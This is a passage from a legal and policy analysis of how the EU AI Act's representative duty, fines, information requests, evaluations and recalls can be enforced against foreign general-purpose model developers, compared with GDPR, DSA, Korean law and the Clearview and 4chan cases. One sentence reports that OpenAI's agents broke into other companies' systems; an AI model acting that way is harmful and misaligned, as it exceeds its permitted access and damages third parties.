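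The rule gives the AI Office a warning from someone who has seen the developer's documents. But the AI Office loses its contact in Europe just when it has the most questions, and the developer is in breach of Article 54 until it finds a replacement. Lawmakers could have required the representative to report the problem and stay in the role. The representative also has a commercial reason to hesitate, because the developer pays its fee.

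### Who can be fined

A representative that ignores these duties risks little. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, applies only to providers. Friedl argued that authorities could fine representatives under Article 99(4)(b), but that provision covers representatives' obligations "pursuant to Article 22" (on high-risk AI systems) and doesn't mention Article 54.

There may be two ways round this. Article 99(5) penalises misleading answers to national authorities and isn't limited to particular kinds of company, so it could cover a model provider's representative. Article 99(1) also requires member states to set penalties for infringements by "operators", which include authorised representatives. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute explains in its analysis of the Act, and a representative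 would probably use that to challenge a national fine.

The developer risks far more, with a maximum fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 doesn't mention representatives, but it covers infringements of "the relevant provisions" of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute thinks very plausibly include Article 54. Even if a court disagreed, the Commission could formally request that the developer appoint a representative and then fine it for refusing, which is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101.

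Article 99 of the Act caps small companies' fines at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, but only for fines under that article. Article 101 has no such rule for small developers, so a foreign startup with a turnover of €5 million still faces a ceiling of €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is €150,000. The Commission would be unlikely to fine it close to €15 million, because fines must be proportionate.

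### The same duty in other laws

The EU has used representatives for years to deal with companies that have no office in Europe, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar arrangement.

| Law | Who must appoint | Liability of the representative | Maximum fine for not appointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54 | Non-EU provider that places a non-exempt general-purpose model on the EU market | No Commission fines; national fines uncertain | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
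| GDPR, Article 27 | Company with no EU establishment that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there | Only for its own limited duties | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Online intermediary with no EU establishment that offers its services in the EU | Can be liable for the provider's breaches | 6% of worldwide turnover |
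| South Korea AI Basic Act, Article 36 | AI business with no address or office in Korea that passes a size threshold | The foreign business answers for its agent's breaches | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The GDPR does not require a representative for public bodies, or for companies that process personal data only occasionally and at low risk. Where one is required, it must be in a member state where some of the people whose data is processed live. One of the GDPR's recitals suggests that authorities can take enforcement proceedings against the representative when the company breaks the rules, which worried firms that offered to act as representatives. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, later concluded that the representative is liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records and responding to orders for information. The English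 High Court took a similar view in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021). The claimant had sued an American company's UK representative over a profile of him in the company's database, and the court held that he had sued the wrong party.

Moonshot also needs a GDPR representative, because the Kimi app collects data from Europeans. The same firm can fill both roles, but each role needs its own mandate.

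The Digital Services Act covers intermediaries such as hosting companies, online marketplaces and social networks. It would apply to a hub, but not to a lab merely because the lab uploads files there. Of the four laws, it is the strictest about liability, and it requires a company to give its representative enough powers and resources to cooperate. If a company appoints nobody, any member state may take action against it, so the company can face 27 national authorities instead of one.

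In South Korea, a foreign AI business must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any of the size thresholds in the enforcement decree. These include total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), and an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year. The agent's tasks include submitting the results of the safety measures that apply to the largest models.

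Moonshot probably passes the threshold for AI services if its sales outside Korea count. Developer B earns nothing, and people who use its model through a hosting company are most naturally counted as the host's users, so B doesn't need an agent even if its model is popular in Korea. Korea's thresholds are easier to apply than the EU's test of market placement. But an agent could easily cost more than the fine for not appointing one, even after the grace period ends.

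If the AI Act made representatives liable for the developer's breaches, as the Digital Services Act does, the AI Office would have someone in Europe to fine, and representatives would check their clients much more carefully. But a small firm would be very unwise to accept a possible €15 million fine on behalf of a lab in Hangzhou without a large deposit or insurance. Moonshot could perhaps afford that, but a smaller lab might find nobody willing to represent it, and then the AI Office would have no contact at all. Requiring developers to pay a deposit into an EU account might be better, though it would also give them another reason to deny that the Act applies.

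### Developers that deny being on the market

A developer must appoint a representative if it places a model on the EU market. A developer that denies placing a model there also denies needing a representative, so the authority has nobody in Europe with whom to settle the question.

In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek under the GDPR what it did with Italian users' data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, although people in Italy were using the app. The authority rejected this argument and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

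DeepSeek's position was weak because it ran a service with users in Italy. Developer B, which only uploads weights, has a stronger argument, and Developer C, whose licence excludes Europe, has a stronger one still. Appointing a representative would be risky for C because the Commission could treat the appointment as a sign that C expected to supply the EU, which would undermine the exclusion. C's lawyers would probably advise against it, or at least suggest a mandate stating that C doesn't accept that the Act applies.

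The circularity doesn't give the developer a legal defence. The Commission can decide for itself that the model is on the market, and if it is right, the developer was already in breach when it released the model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer that believes it is outside the Act can therefore make that case, but it would have to hire lawyers in Europe.

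If a developer has no representative, the AI Office can still take these steps:

- It can send a request for information directly to the developer. The request must state a deadline and mention the possible fines for bad answers.
- It can formally request that the developer comply with Article 54.
- It can fine the developer for having no representative, for ignoring the requests, or both.
- It can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, if that is necessary and appropriate.

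The last step would be disproportionate if the only problem were a missing representative. All four steps depend on the developer reading its mail and caring what the AI Office thinks.

### What the AI Office gains from a representative

An authorised representative gives the AI Office an address in Europe. If a Chinese developer appoints a firm in Vienna, for example, the Office can write to that firm without settling whether serving papers in Beijing needs China's consent.

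Appointing a representative also means that a copy of the documentation is already in Europe. This could matter a good deal with Chinese developers such as Moonshot, since Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations there to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Moonshot has already given the documentation to its representative, the AI Office can get it without asking anyone in Beijing. But the representative can't supply documents that Moonshot never handed over, and a developer worried about the law might hand over very little.

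The representative can also explain things to regulators. The AI Act's recitals describe the representative of a company that sells high-risk systems as its contact person in the EU, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes. This role is modest but useful when a regulator in Brussels needs to know which of a lab's many model versions a report refers to.

Appointing a representative doesn't bring any of the developer's money to Europe. The AI Office can't collect Moonshot's fine from a firm in Vienna that Moonshot pays a few thousand euros a year. The representative doesn't control the weights either, so it can't delete a repository on Hugging Face, stop a release or change the model. The AI Office may ask it for access to a closed model, but it can provide that access only if the developer cooperates. The AI Office doesn't need the representative's help to access open weights.

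### How to find out whether a developer has one

Outsiders can't easily tell who has complied with Article 54. The article doesn't require the developer to publish its representative's name or notify the AI Office, which receives a copy of the mandate only if it asks. By contrast, the GDPR requires companies to name their representative in their privacy notices, and the Digital Services Act requires them to publish the name and contact details and notify the national authority.

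The best public clue to whether a developer has appointed a representative is its training summary, since the Commission's template includes a space for the representative's name and contact details. But most Chinese developers haven't published a summary. A privacy notice may name a representative, but usually the one for the GDPR, whose mandate may not cover the AI Act.

A company that wants to build on a foreign model should first work out whether the developer needs a representative. If the model isn't exempt, the company can ask the developer for the representative's name and a copy of the mandate. It should check that the representative appears in an EU company register, that the mandate refers to Article 54 and covers the model, and that the parties signed it before the model's release. The developer doesn't have to show the mandate to customers, but a refusal would be a reason for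 caution.

Finding no representative proves little by itself. The developer may have appointed one without publishing the name, its model may qualify for the open-source exemption, or the developer may dispute that the model is on the market.

Some foreign developers have representatives. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter sells this service, wrote in December 2026 that it represents providers of general-purpose models and had found the AI Office very cooperative before enforcement began. Mätzler also reported that the AI Office's first information requests showed it expected providers to have appointed a representative by then. Prighter has an interest in developers taking the duty seriously, but it also sees the correspondence. Neither report shows how many developers lack a representative, and there is no public list to count from.

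Compliance with the GDPR's duty to appoint a representative isn't much easier to measure, even though the duty has applied since 2018. Companies don't have to register their representatives, so there is no official count of those that should have one and don't. The evidence is mostly individual cases. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, for having no representative in the EU. It also ordered the site to appoint one or pay a further €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000.

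Pressure from a regulator can quickly lead a company to appoint a representative when the company wants to keep its users. South Korea's privacy regulator wrote to DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and by 10 February DeepSeek had appointed a domestic agent under the country's privacy law. A few days later, the regulator still arranged for the app stores to suspend new downloads because it had found problems with how DeepSeek handled personal data.

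## Enforcing a rule against a developer with no local presence

A representative in Vienna gives the AI Office an address, but the developer in Beijing can still refuse to cooperate. If Moonshot, or Developer B, ignored every message from Brussels, the Commission could still fine it, because no step in the procedure needs the developer's consent. The Commission would then have difficulty collecting the fine.

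### Requests for information

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. If a developer refuses to talk, the case begins with a formal request.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the developer or its representative must answer. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

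The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some leading developers got no such questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

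The Commission hasn't published the list of recipients, so it isn't confirmed that any Chinese developer is on it. But Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not replied to informal questions. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit that description, since MiniMax was the only Chinese provider whose summary the AI Accountability Lab could find. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, and it would be surprising if none of them were Chinese.

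If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv. This resembles EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but must answer one made by formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't draw this distinction, so the Commission may be choosing to be patient. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was ready to do everything needed to make companies comply.

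Chinese law also restricts what a lab in Beijing may give to foreign authorities, and Chinese officials can enter its offices. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached the American company Anthropic. Such a lab has good reason to be careful about sending documents to Brussels, even if the AI Act requires it to send them.

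### Testing the model without the developer

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access for this purpose, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines to include weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would track the testers.

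If a closed model's developer does not respond, testers could probably do little more than buy access as ordinary customers. Open weights make this much less of a problem, because the AI Office can download them. Testing K3 for a week on 64 chips, the minimum number Moonshot recommends, would cost about $21,500 at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. The Commission could easily afford several times that.

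Testing K3 would show what it can do, but the safety duties mostly concern Moonshot's checks before release, and only Moonshot has the records. The Commission would have to treat the lack of records as a breach in itself.

The AI Office also needs people to do the testing. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted a slightly smaller team of 36 in July. A New York Times investigation found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

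*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, further questions about recent safety incidents. That month, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model provider yet. Its unit of about 40 people will be tempted to spend its time on companies that reply, because a case against a lab in China that doesn't reply would produce less for the same effort.

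A European company that builds a product on a foreign model can help with enforcement to some extent by reporting the model's developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company would often be the first to notice that the documentation it is entitled to doesn't exist.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

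Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a journalist asked what the Act could do about it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

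A recall usually means that a product comes back to its maker or goes out of use. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what they mean for a model, especially one that thousands of people have copied. Moonshot could close its app and API to Europeans, delete its own repository and ask the hosting companies it has contracts with to stop offering the model, but it could not retrieve the other copies. EU law doesn't generally require the impossible, so a court would probably accept the steps it could take as compliance.

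If Moonshot did nothing, the Commission would need the help of companies within its reach. It couldn't itself switch off a server in Beijing or delete the repository, which is on Hugging Face's computers.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. These can include measures to keep a model off the market. For an open-weight model, they would be most useful before the weights are released. But the Act doesn't mention interim measures against model providers, so a developer could argue, with some force, that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power.

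### Calculating the fine

The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The reply can be up to 50 pages long and must be in an official EU language, with translations of any Chinese documents. The person who submits it needs written proof of authority and an electronic signature that meets EU standards. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. If nothing arrives, the Commission can decide the case on the evidence it has.

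The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Developer B could dispute this if it sincerely believed that European law did not apply to a Korean lab giving away files. That argument becomes much weaker once B has received a letter explaining the Commission's view.

The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the €15 million limit applies to developers with turnover below €500 million.

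| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Developer B) | €0 | €15 million | Not defined |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

The fine should be far below the limit in most cases, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For B, even a €1 million fine could be more than the lab has.

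The last row matters for a lab like Alibaba's, which belongs to a very large group. Article 101 refers to providers' turnover and doesn't mention their parent companies. In competition cases, EU courts often treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single business, and the Commission would presumably want to do the same here. A subsidiary that develops the model could reply that only its own sales count under the Act.

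The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings pause it. A developer that never publishes its training summary remains in breach, so it can't wait for the time limit to expire.

### Delivering the papers

An EU decision addressed to a company takes effect when the Commission notifies the company, so a developer could try to make itself hard to notify. Under the July regulation, documents to and from the Commission are normally sent electronically. The regulation allows registered mail and hand delivery as a last resort, but only for documents sent to the Commission. It contains no special rule for a developer abroad that has no representative and doesn't answer email.

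A 1972 competition ruling by the Court of Justice helps the Commission. In 1969 the Commission had fined several dye makers, including the British company ICI, for fixing prices, when Britain was still outside the European Community. It delivered the decision to ICI's German subsidiary, and ICI argued that the delivery was invalid. The Court held that ICI couldn't rely on a defect in delivery, because it had known the full contents of the decision and had challenged it in time.

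That reasoning works best against a company that challenges the decision in court, because the challenge shows that the company has read it. A developer that never responds gives the Commission no such proof. If the notification is valid, though, ignoring it is a bad strategy, because the developer has only about two months to bring a challenge. After that, the fine is final even if the Commission was wrong about whether uploading weights places a model on the EU market.

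China may also object to the delivery itself. It is a party to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad, but it doesn't accept service by post. The treaty also covers only civil and commercial matters, which probably excludes a regulatory fine. The Commission could ask China to deliver the papers, but China would have little reason to agree.

### Collecting the money

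Inside the EU, collecting a fine is fairly easy. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that requires a company to pay money is enforceable in every member state. The national authority checks that the document is authentic but doesn't reconsider the case. Bailiffs can then seize bank accounts, trade marks and money that European customers owe the company.

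To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would need a foreign court, and courts traditionally refuse to collect another state's taxes and penalties. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let India claim unpaid tax from a British company that was being wound up. The model law that most American states use for recognising foreign money judgments likewise leaves out fines. China's rules allow its courts to recognise foreign court judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a Commission fine isn't a court judgment.

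The amount the Commission can collect therefore depends on what the developer has in Europe. Suppose it fines Moonshot €15 million, and European customers and app stores owe Moonshot €2 million at any one time. The Commission could take that €2 million, and more as new payments fell due, until Moonshot paid the fine or stopped selling in Europe. If Moonshot left, the rest of the fine would go unpaid, but Moonshot would lose its European income. Developer B has no customers, so the Commission would collect nothing from it.

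The Commission has five years to enforce a fine after it becomes final, and each attempt at collection restarts that period, with no overall limit. The fine might not matter to B now, but it would if B later wanted to open an office in Paris, or if a company with European assets wanted to buy it.

### Clearview and 4chan

Other regulators have already fined internet companies that have no office in their territory. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them. Several European regulators treated this as monitoring people in the EU, fined Clearview under the GDPR and ordered it to delete its data on residents of their countries.

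Clearview argued mainly that the law didn't apply because it had no office or customers in Europe. The French regulator added a penalty of €100,000 for every day of delay, and in 2023 it demanded €5.2 million under it. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Clearview never filed an objection in the Netherlands, so it can no longer appeal there.

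Clearview did contest the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal found that the law didn't cover the company because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. One of its reasons was that Clearview's own activity could fall under British law because it was related to its customers' monitoring. A regulator might likewise want to tie an open-weight developer to a country through what other people do with its model, but the AI Act has no equivalent wording about related activities.

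Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has had a similar experience with 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate fines. 4chan didn't answer. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, and larger fines followed in March 2026. 4chan's lawyers said the company wouldn't pay.

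| Regulator and company | Order | Sum | Ruling on jurisdiction | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Clearview (2022) | Stop collecting, delete data, appoint a representative | €20 million | Regulator found that the GDPR applies | Nothing, as far as is known |
| France, Clearview (2022–23) | Stop collecting, delete data | €20 million, then €5.2 million for delay | Regulator found that the GDPR applies | Nothing, as far as is known |
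| Netherlands, Clearview (2024) | Stop the violations | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for delay | Regulator found that the GDPR applies; no objection filed | Nothing, as far as is known |
| UK data regulator, Clearview (2022) | Stop collecting, delete data | £7.5 million | Tribunal for Clearview in 2023, higher tribunal for the regulator in 2025 | Nothing, as far as is known |
| Ofcom, 4chan (2025–26) | Answer information requests; later, add age checks and assess risks | £20,000 plus daily penalties, then £520,000 | 4chan disputes it in a US court | Nothing, as far as is known |

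To settle privacy claims in the United States, where it can't ignore the courts, Clearview agreed to give the people in its database a 23% stake in the company. Nationality matters less than presence in these cases. Chinese-owned TikTok runs its European business through an Irish company, so when Ireland's data regulator fined it €530 million in 2025, it challenged the fine in court.

Besides refusing to pay, 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, together with the forum Kiwi Farms. It argued that the British demands violated its right to free speech. It also complained that Ofcom had emailed its notices without using the treaty procedure for serving legal papers in the United States. The AI Office could face the same complaint. Ofcom says it is immune from such a suit because it is a public authority of a foreign state.

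The dispute also led to proposals for shield laws. Preston Byrne, one of 4chan's lawyers, drafted a model bill called the GRANITE Act, and legislators in Wyoming introduced a version of it. The bill would stop local courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders and let Americans sue the governments behind them. A precedent is the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American standards of free speech.

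An American lab that only publishes weights could try the same arguments against the AI Office, but it would have to persuade a court that publishing weights is speech. American courts have sometimes protected computer code as speech, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the outcome is hard to predict. A demand for a safety report is also less obviously censorship than an order to remove posts.

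### Suing a foreign developer in an American court

The Commission can fine a developer by sending it a decision, but American states can't. California's attorney general has to sue, and the court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that particular defendant. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has read the Constitution to require that a defendant from elsewhere have "minimum contacts" with the state, so that suing it there is fair.

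A company can be sued over anything in the place where it is at home, usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the lawsuit must be connected to something the company deliberately did in or towards the state where it is sued. A Chinese lab is at home in China, so California would have to connect its lawsuit to such an act.

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the actress Shirley Jones sued a writer and an editor of a Florida tabloid in California over an article about her. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because they had written about a Californian's life in California, knowing that the harm would occur there. The Court narrowed this idea in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014). A policeman in Georgia had seized money from two gamblers who lived in Nevada, and the Court held that they couldn't sue him in Nevada just because they felt the loss there.

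An upload from Seoul looks more like *Walden*, because B has published a file for everyone and California is only one of the places where people may use or misuse it. *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) also supports B. A British company sold metal-cutting machines to the United States through an American distributor, and one injured a worker in New Jersey. The Court held that New Jersey could not hear the claim because the company had targeted the American market as a whole without singling out that state.

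A 2025 ruling makes it easier for plaintiffs in California to sue online businesses based elsewhere. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear online and later sued Shopify, the Canadian company that had processed the payment, accusing it of secretly collecting his data. Shopify argued that it could not be sued in California because it treated Californians like everyone else. In *Briskin v. Shopify*, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument by ten votes to one. It held that an online business can be sued in California for what it deliberately does to someone there, even if it does the same to people everywhere.

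This would help a great deal against Moonshot, which exchanges messages with Californians' phones through its servers and bills Californian businesses. It would help much less against B, because B's files reach Californians from a hub's servers and B may not learn that anyone in the state has downloaded them. Shopify, by contrast, put tracking software on Briskin's phone and knew roughly where the phone was. A court could still stretch *Briskin* to cover B, on the ground that offering files for download is a deliberate act towards everyone who takes them, but that seems less likely than not.

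New York is harder still, because its statute on suing out-of-state defendants doesn't go as far as the Constitution allows. It generally requires the defendant to have done business in the state, or to have caused harm there in certain ways. B's best-known link to New York is a free account with Hugging Face, which has its headquarters there, and that is weak evidence that B does business in the state.

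A federal frontier law would have a better chance. For federal claims, a court can add up a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), the same western appeals court let a Japanese film company sue the Hong Kong operators of a video site, who had hosted it in Utah and paid for a service that made it load faster for North American viewers. B's use of an American hub is a similar choice, although those operators earned money from advertising and B doesn't. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits Congress less strictly than the states in this area. Congress could therefore probably let American courts hear suits against anyone who publishes a frontier model on an American hub.

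No American court appears to have decided whether it has jurisdiction over a Chinese AI developer that only publishes weights. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California for copyright infringement in September 2025. But MiniMax sells a video service to Americans, so a ruling in that case would mostly affect companies that also sell services to Americans, such as Moonshot.

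If a defendant doesn't appear, a court with jurisdiction can enter a default judgment. The attorney general would then have the same problem as the Commission and would need to find assets in the United States. B, as a small developer, would owe no penalty under SB 53 anyway.

### Complying to keep market access

Many lawyers in Brussels would say that collecting fines is the wrong test, because companies mostly comply with EU rules without being forced to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that a large, attractive market with strict rules can set standards for the world, because companies can't move its consumers elsewhere and it is often cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than several versions.

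Parts of the Brussels effect fit AI models well. Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, so a lab that respects European copyright opt-outs at all will probably do so in the model everyone uses. DeepSeek V4's documentation, whose headings match the EU's own form, looks like an example of the effect, as does MiniMax's training summary.

Signatures to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties, are a rough measure of developers' willingness to cooperate. Signing makes dealing with the AI Office easier. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined the signatories' task force. But the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories before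 enforcement began, without Meta or the Chinese developers.

The companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are mainly those with a European business to protect. Meta is an exception because it has a large business in Europe but refused to sign. The Commission can still fine it effectively because it has an Irish subsidiary and European advertising income. The absence of Chinese signatories matters more, because Chinese companies are the most important open-weight developers. A developer can comply without signing, but the missing summaries of training data suggest that most Chinese developers don't.

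Signing also doesn't guarantee much. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training summary, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission had no power to fine providers at that point, but it would be a bad sign if the larger ones were still hesitant a year from now.

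Suppose that Moonshot's European customers bring in €20 million a year, of which €8 million is profit, and that full compliance would cost €3 million a year. Moonshot should comply, even if it expects never to pay a fine, because losing access to the European market would cost it more. If compliance cost €10 million, or if European sales were a tenth as large, it would do better to leave Europe or ignore the rules until someone stopped it. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, summed up DeepSeek's 2025 as a "Regulatory Storm, Global Surge", so DeepSeek grew worldwide despite trouble with regulators in several countries.

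The threat of exclusion from Europe is weak against B because B makes no profit there and can't really be excluded. Ofcom's investigations led several small file-sharing sites to block British visitors, which ended most of the problem in Britain. But if B withdrew its model from Europe, the copies already there would remain.

B still has some reason to comply, because it wants people to use its model, and a European bank or hospital may refuse to build on a model with no copyright policy or training summary. Below the systemic-risk threshold, B owes only those two documents, and a few weeks of work could win it cautious users. Above the threshold, B would also need to run a proper safety programme and hire a representative, which costs much more, and most of its users would never ask for either. The Brussels effect may therefore be enough to get B to carry out the easy duties, but not the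 ones that matter most for safety.

Developer D, the anonymous group, has no reason to comply. It wants no European customers and has no reputation under a real name, and its users know the model is undocumented. If investigators identified a member living in Europe, that person could be fined, since the Act allows a provider to be an individual, and bailiffs could collect the fine from their bank account. The Commission would first have to prove the commercial activity that makes someone a provider.

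## Acting on the hubs, clouds and app stores that carry a foreign model

The Commission can't collect a fine from Developer B, but B depends on other companies to deliver its model to Europeans. Hugging Face stores the files, hosting companies run copies of them and internet providers carry the traffic. Moonshot also relies on Apple and Google to put the Kimi app on people's phones. Many of these carriers have staff, customers or bank accounts in Europe, so they can't easily ignore a regulator. But European law gives authorities much clearer powers over companies that carry an app or a web page than over companies that carry model weights.

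### Notices and orders

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* sets common rules for intermediaries, because national laws on illegal content had begun to diverge. It doesn't require a hub or an app store to check everything that users upload. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of the content and doesn't remove it quickly. Illegal content means any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through a related activity such as selling a product.

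An authority could plausibly apply that definition to weights whose developer has ignored the AI Act. The hub could answer that the Act requires the developer to write a training summary, and that a missing summary doesn't make the weights themselves illegal.

Article 16 lets anyone, including an authority, notify a host of illegal content. The host must decide promptly and carefully how to respond, but it may decide to do nothing. A notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice based on the claims that B placed its model on the EU market through an American hub and that the open-source exemption doesn't apply would almost certainly not meet that standard.

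Under Article 9 of the DSA, a carrier that receives an order from a court or authority must report what it did in response. Article 9 doesn't itself empower anyone to order a removal. That power must come from another EU or national law, and the order must state it. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers orders in a separate section, although authorities can submit them through the same web portal as notices.

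### Whether product law supplies the power

Under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, if nothing else would work against a serious risk, the national authorities that check products can require a website or app to remove content that refers to a dangerous product, or to display a warning. If the operator refuses, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

The AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. The Kimi app is a system, so the power covers it. The AI Office can exercise the power itself because Moonshot made both the app and the model inside it. K3's weights are only a model. The AI Office can request that Moonshot recall them, but the Act gives it no power to order Hugging Face to delete them.

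The distinction can produce odd results on a single website. Hugging Face hosts small demonstration apps as well as model files, and a demonstration that lets visitors chat with K3 is an AI system. An authority could therefore have the demonstration removed as a last resort, while the model files, which anyone could use to build another one, stayed online.

A court could still order a removal on other grounds, such as copyright, if national law allows it. For weights that break only the AI Act's rules on models, the AI Office seems limited to making an informal request or sending an Article 16 notice. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding a sentence that extends the removal power to models. That would help the AI Office more against Developer B than a larger fine.

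### The hub

Hugging Face's headquarters are in New York, but its founders also set up a company in Paris, which gives French regulators and courts a local company to order or fine. If the Paris company is Hugging Face's main establishment in the EU, the French regulator Arcom supervises most of its duties under the Digital Services Act.

Hugging Face's content policy bans unlawful material, malware and infringement of other people's rights, among other things. Users can report a repository, and the company can remove it, add a warning or restrict who downloads it. The policy seems aimed mainly at harmful or infringing content. A model with no summary of its training data doesn't fit that description well, though the ban on unlawful material might be broad enough to cover it.

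Hugging Face has disabled models before. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model he had trained on 4chan posts. The company first restricted access and then stopped downloads, although people had reportedly downloaded the model more than a thousand times by then.

Exact mirrors on the same hub are easy to find. Each large file there has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and identical files have identical hashes. Hugging Face could search for K3's hashes and find copies under any name. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a defamation case, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of a post they had found illegal. The same reasoning would suit mirrors well. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the search would miss fine-tuned or compressed versions. Hugging Face could still find those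 whose pages name K3 as the original model.

### Hosting companies and internet providers

A cloud company that rents out servers is a host under the Digital Services Act, and an authority can notify it that a customer is doing something illegal. But a company that downloads K3 and sells access to it can't claim to be merely storing someone else's content, because it chose the model itself.

That doesn't make the company responsible for Moonshot's missing safety tests, because the AI Act has no importer or distributor role for models. If the company adds a chat interface and sells the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI system, and the product-safety powers apply to that system. American proposals to make hosts liable for foreign models would go much further.

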